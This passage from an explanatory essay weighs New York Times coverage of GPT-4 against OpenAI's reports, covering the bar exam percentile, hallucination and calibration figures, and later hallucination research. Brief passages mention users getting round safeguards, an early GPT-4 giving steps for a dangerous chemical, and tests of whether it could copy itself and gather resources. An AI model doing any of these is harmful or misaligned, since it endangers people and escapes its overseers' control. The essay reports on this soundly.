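Martínez also checked the score. When he repeated the multiple-choice half, GPT-4 got 75.6% of the questions right, almost exactly the original result. He had more doubts about the written half. Katz's team had compared GPT-4's essays with "good answers" published by Maryland, but Maryland doesn't say what scores those answers received. The graders were lawyers without reported training in marking bar exams, and they did not use the official guidelines. Independent lawyers marked some essays without knowing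 who had written them, and their scores matched or exceeded the team's. Even a small error would matter, though. If the true writing score was nine points lower, GPT-4 would fall from the 48th percentile to the 31st on that half among July test takers.

Reuters reported in *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) that Katz and Bommarito stood by the 90th percentile and called it conservative. Their reasons were that they had discarded GPT-4's high essay scores and compared it with people who took the exam before the pandemic. Neither reason addresses the main objection. Discarding high scores doesn't make February's test takers typical, and the July chart that Martínez used also predates the pandemic.

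OpenAI has said very little about GPT-4's bar exam result. It declined to comment for Tech Brew's *Can GPT-4 do as well on the bar exam as OpenAI claims?* (2024). A spokesperson referred Live Science to the appendix of the technical report, where one line credits the collaborators with running the exam but doesn't explain the percentile.

The July figure, about the 68th percentile, seems the fairest match for the guide's word "students". Comparing GPT-4 only with people who passed measures something different and isn't very informative, since candidates have little reason to aim far above the pass mark. Either way, GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, which Martínez put at only about the 2nd percentile among first-time takers. Metz and Collins could hardly have known all this in March 2023, and they attributed the claim to OpenAI. But in the news story, Metz wrote without attribution that GPT-4 could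 "ace" the exam.

### Passing the exam and practising law

The bar exam tests general principles, not the law of any particular state. Half the marks come from multiple-choice questions, which are nothing like a lawyer's daily work. Human candidates take the exam without books, whereas GPT-4 had learned from more legal text than any of them could read. GPT-4 did worse on the other half, the writing tasks, which are closer to legal practice.

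Rob Scott, a lawyer and co-founder of a legal AI company, told Tech Brew that language models were "very good" at summaries and outlines but often invented legal conclusions. He wanted experienced lawyers to check everything, much as Metz had advised when GPT-4 came out.

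## OpenAI's warnings and the balance of the coverage

Much like Metz, OpenAI asked customers to check GPT-4's work. In its technical report, OpenAI called the model "not fully reliable" and urged "great care" where mistakes could have serious consequences. Depending on the use, such care could mean having a person review the output, giving the model trusted material to work from, or avoiding high-stakes tasks.

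According to the report, GPT-4 could make simple reasoning errors that seemed odd in such a capable model, accept obviously false statements from a user, and write code with security holes. It could also be "confidently wrong" without double-checking its work. In one example, the model had to supply the surname of a guitarist and rock singer named Elvis who was the son of an actor. It chose Presley, but the answer was Perkins.

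OpenAI also wrote in the system card that the launch version of GPT-4 continued to "reinforce social biases and worldviews" and could reproduce demeaning stereotypes of marginalised groups.

### How much more reliable was GPT-4?

OpenAI measured two kinds of hallucination. In one, the model states something false about the world. In the other, it is supposed to use only a text the user supplied but adds something, such as an invented detail in a summary. GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 at avoiding the first kind and 29 points higher at avoiding the second.

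These gains don't show how often GPT-4 was wrong, but OpenAI's launch announcement allows an estimate. It described the 19-point improvement on factual questions as "40% higher." If 19 points was 40% of GPT-3.5's score, GPT-3.5 scored about 48% and GPT-4 about 67%, so GPT-4 still failed on roughly a third of the questions.

OpenAI had chosen hard questions for the test, so an ordinary user would probably have seen fewer errors. It built the test from real answers that people had flagged as false. If those answers came from ChatGPT, as seems likely, the test was also biased against GPT-3.5, because it consisted of questions the older model had got wrong. Fortune's AI editor, Jeremy Kahn, reported in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe…’* (2023) that GPT-4 was 40% more likely to give factual answers, but he didn't mention that the test was hard.

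### What the calibration error means

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it gives each option a probability. If the model is well calibrated, about 80% of the options it gives an 80% probability are correct. To calculate the calibration error, researchers group the options by probability and find the gap in each group between the average probability and the share of options that were correct. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

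After the first stage of training, GPT-4's calibration error was 0.007, an average gap of less than one percentage point. After the second stage, which uses human ratings, it was 0.074, or about seven points. Options to which the model gave a 90% probability might then be correct only 83% of the time. (They might also be correct 97% of the time, since the figure doesn't show whether the model was too confident or not confident enough.)

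The result shows that GPT-4 had useful information about which of its answers were likely to be right, and that the training that made it a better assistant damaged some of that information. A seven-point gap isn't enormous, though, and ChatGPT's users never saw these probabilities. Good calibration also doesn't make a model accurate. A model that guesses among four options and gives each 25% is perfectly calibrated, but it is right only a quarter of the time.

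### Why a more truthful model can be more dangerous

OpenAI argued in the system card that hallucinations can become more dangerous as a model becomes more truthful, because people who find it right about familiar subjects start to trust it on unfamiliar ones and check it less.

If a model is wrong 20% of the time and a wary user checks 90% of its answers, catching every error among them, the user believes a false answer 2% of the time. If a better model is wrong only 10% of the time but the user checks only half of its answers, that figure rises to 5%. OpenAI gave no measurements showing that users behave this way, so the argument shows only that the danger can grow as models improve.

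It applies rather well to the guide, because most readers couldn't judge a treatment plan themselves but learned that GPT-4 had impressed a cardiologist.

### What reached readers of the Times

Metz passed on the general message that GPT-4 was unreliable. In the two articles, he described its invented web addresses, arithmetic errors and odd behaviour under role-play, and reported Altman's modest remarks about its reasoning. He also reported that OpenAI was withholding image input and not disclosing the amount of training data.

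Neither article mentions bias, calibration or GPT-4's tendency to believe false statements from users. The news story mentions only one number that OpenAI withheld. The technical report also gives no details of the model's size, its hardware, the computing power used to train it, how OpenAI assembled the data or the training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons.

The articles also leave out the more than 50 outside experts who tested early versions of GPT-4 for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI began recruiting them in August 2022, from fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk, nuclear risk, law and healthcare, and used their findings to change the model. When an expert described a way of making a dangerous chemical with kitchen supplies, an early version supplied the steps, but the launch version refused. The news story's passage headed "Tested by humans" is instead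 about people who rated ChatGPT's ordinary answers.

The Alignment Research Center, an outside group, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't yet. Many readers would have been surprised that anyone thought this worth testing.

Metz left out OpenAI's safety work, which included results favorable to the company as well as alarming ones. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content, and that it produced toxic text in 0.73% of cases on a standard test, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. Metz may have covered some of this in other articles that month.

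### Was the coverage fair?

Six of the guide's ten headings praise GPT-4, two praise it with a reservation ("Sort of" and "up to a point"), and two report failures. The text is more mixed than the headings. The item on accuracy includes the mistake about Etzioni's job, and the one on medical expertise warns that GPT-4 won't always perform so well.

Nobody seems to have published a criticism of either article, so the arguments on each side have to come from the articles and from what others wrote about GPT-4. In the guide's defence, its title mentions the flaws, and GPT-4 was a large improvement on GPT-3.5. Hallucination was not new, and a guide to a new model can reasonably spend most of its space on what is new.

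The order and length of the guide's items suggest that it was still too generous. OpenAI introduced the model's unreliability with the words "Most importantly", but the guide puts hallucination last and gives it about 60 words, compared with about 150 for exam results. The introduction also describes GPT-4 as "even wowing doctors with its medical advice", although the guide includes only one doctor, Gehi.

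The news story was similarly weak on customers. Metz did not ask whether GPT-4 was reliable enough to find information for Morgan Stanley's financial advisers. Aaron Kalb, co-founder of the data-cataloguing company Alation, told Kahn that GPT-4 was probably unsuitable when users didn't already know the answer, unless it invented things as rarely as an expert analyst would. He thought limiting the model to a particular set of documents might not be enough. Kalb wasn't neutral, since his company sells software for finding data, but readers would have benefited from his objection.

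In the guide, Metz and Collins explained hallucination by writing that chatbots "do not have an understanding of what is true and what is not". That is too dismissive, or at least too simple. After GPT-4's first stage of training, the probabilities it assigned to answers on multiple-choice questions almost exactly matched how often those answers were correct, which would be very unlikely if it had no information about which answers were true. A better explanation would have been that GPT-4 often answers despite having some indication that the answer is doubtful.

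### Fortune, Scientific American and Gary Marcus

Other journalists gave OpenAI's warnings more prominence. Guzman put "still limited" in Fortune's launch-day headline and quoted Altman's tweet that GPT-4 "seems more impressive on first use" than after more time with it. For a Fortune article published the next day, Kahn asked Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, how the company had reduced hallucinations. He replied: "We just teach it not to hallucinate." Two of Sutskever's colleagues gave more detail, citing the model's larger size, human feedback and extra training on accurate answers to questions. Kahn also watched GPT-4 calculate a couple's tax and told readers he had been unable to check the result.

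Scientific American's *What the New GPT-4 AI Can Do* mentioned bias, weak safeguards and hallucination in its first paragraph. Like the guide, it used outside experts. Jonathan May, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, asked GPT-4 for a Petrarchan sonnet and got a Shakespearean one. When he asked the model about itself, it answered that it was GPT-3 and that GPT-4 didn't exist.

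| | The guide | The news story | Guzman | Kahn | Scientific American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 invents facts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's call for "great care" | No, but experts must check | No, but experts must check | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bias | No | No | No | Briefly | Yes |
| Users can get round the safeguards | No | Yes | Only that it was harder | Yes | Yes |
| Undisclosed model size | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
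| Calibration | No | No | No | No | No |
| The 50 outside experts | No | No | No | No | No |
| A named outsider's own trial | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

Scientific American covered OpenAI's warnings best. The guide had the advantage of more trials, several of which compared GPT-4 directly with GPT-3.5. All five articles omit calibration and the outside experts, so Metz and Collins were not unusual in missing them.

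The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus was much harsher in an essay that Communications of the ACM republished. "GPT-4 is amazing, and GPT-4 is a failure," he wrote. He argued that the model was only quantitatively better than earlier ones, and that OpenAI's list of limitations read like a repeat of problems he had described a year before. He complained that OpenAI was "pretending to be scientific while revealing absolutely nothing".

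That last charge goes too far, because OpenAI published poor exam scores and a chart showing that its own training had damaged the model's calibration. GPT-4 was a failure by the standard of solving truthfulness, but OpenAI didn't claim to have solved it. Marcus made a stronger point when he wrote that outsiders couldn't predict where the model would fail without knowing how OpenAI had built it. Readers of the guide have the same problem, since they can't predict from its examples of failure which question will produce the next one.

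### Hallucination in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now have a better explanation of why models hallucinate. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, start from the problem of telling true statements from false ones. They imagine a list in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors, and use the model as a judge: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They then prove that

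error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is how often the model produces errors when it generates text, and the misclassification rate is how often it misjudges statements on the list. |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures a form of miscalibration. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is small because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. δ is also normally small after the first stage of training. A model that can't tell right birthdays from wrong ones must therefore often produce wrong ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays.

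An earlier form of this argument appeared in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The paper cites "When A.I. Chatbots Hallucinate", which Karen Weise and Metz published in the Times in May 2023.

The second stage of training could teach a model to admit uncertainty, but most tests discourage this. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing, guessing can only help. If a wrong answer lost the model three points, guessing would raise its expected score only when it was more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to penalise wrong answers in this way. Many of the exam results that OpenAI advertised in 2023 came from tests of the kind they criticise.

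OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary published with the paper, shows how much guessing adds to a model's errors. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. The newer model didn't get more questions right, but it was wrong about a third as often because it declined to answer many more.

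OpenAI later reported that GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, made 33% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.2. Like the "40% higher" figure from 2023, this is a relative measure, so users can't tell from it how often to expect an error.

Metz's later reporting covered hallucination at greater length and with more figures. In May 2025, he and Weise wrote that OpenAI's newest reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, were making more factual errors than their predecessor. Their article, republished by The Star as *AI is getting more powerful, but its hallucinations are getting worse* (2025), reports that o3 hallucinated on 33% of questions about public figures, more than twice the rate of the earlier o1. They also cited Vectara, a company that measures how often chatbots add false details when summarising news articles. The best companies had brought that rate down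 to 1% or 2%, but o3 reached 6.8%.

This time, an AI researcher did object. Quoted in Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025), he disputed a recent Times article, almost certainly this one, for suggesting that smarter models hallucinate more. He argued that o3 makes more errors because it makes more attempts. The SimpleQA results partly support him, since they show that a model's error rate depends strongly on how readily it guesses. But users still have to deal with the extra wrong answers. The trend Metz and Weise described did not last, at least according to OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.

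Error rates in 2026 tests varied widely because the tasks differed. In February, the best of six chatbots correctly answered about 95% of multiple-choice questions on that day's news, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*. The chatbots did much worse when a question contained a slightly false premise, a weakness similar to the gullibility OpenAI had warned about in 2023. A May study that let four chatbots answer more freely found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections (Bloomberg Government, *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms*, 2026).

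Metz and Collins worked together again on *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?* (Mickle, Metz and colleagues), a Times investigation of the AI answers that Google shows above its search results. The start-up Oumi ran 4,326 searches for the Times, far more than the handful of trials in the 2023 guide. According to the copy in the Miami Herald, Google's answers were accurate 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had switched to a newer model.

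The article estimates that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. The estimate follows from five trillion searches a year and a 9% error rate, but only if every search produces an AI answer and Oumi's test questions are as hard as ordinary searches. Google said the study had "serious holes", according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

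The answers also became harder to check. In October, the linked websites failed to fully support 37% of the correct answers, and by February that had risen to 56%. So although accuracy improved, the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported by their links fell from about 54% to 40%.
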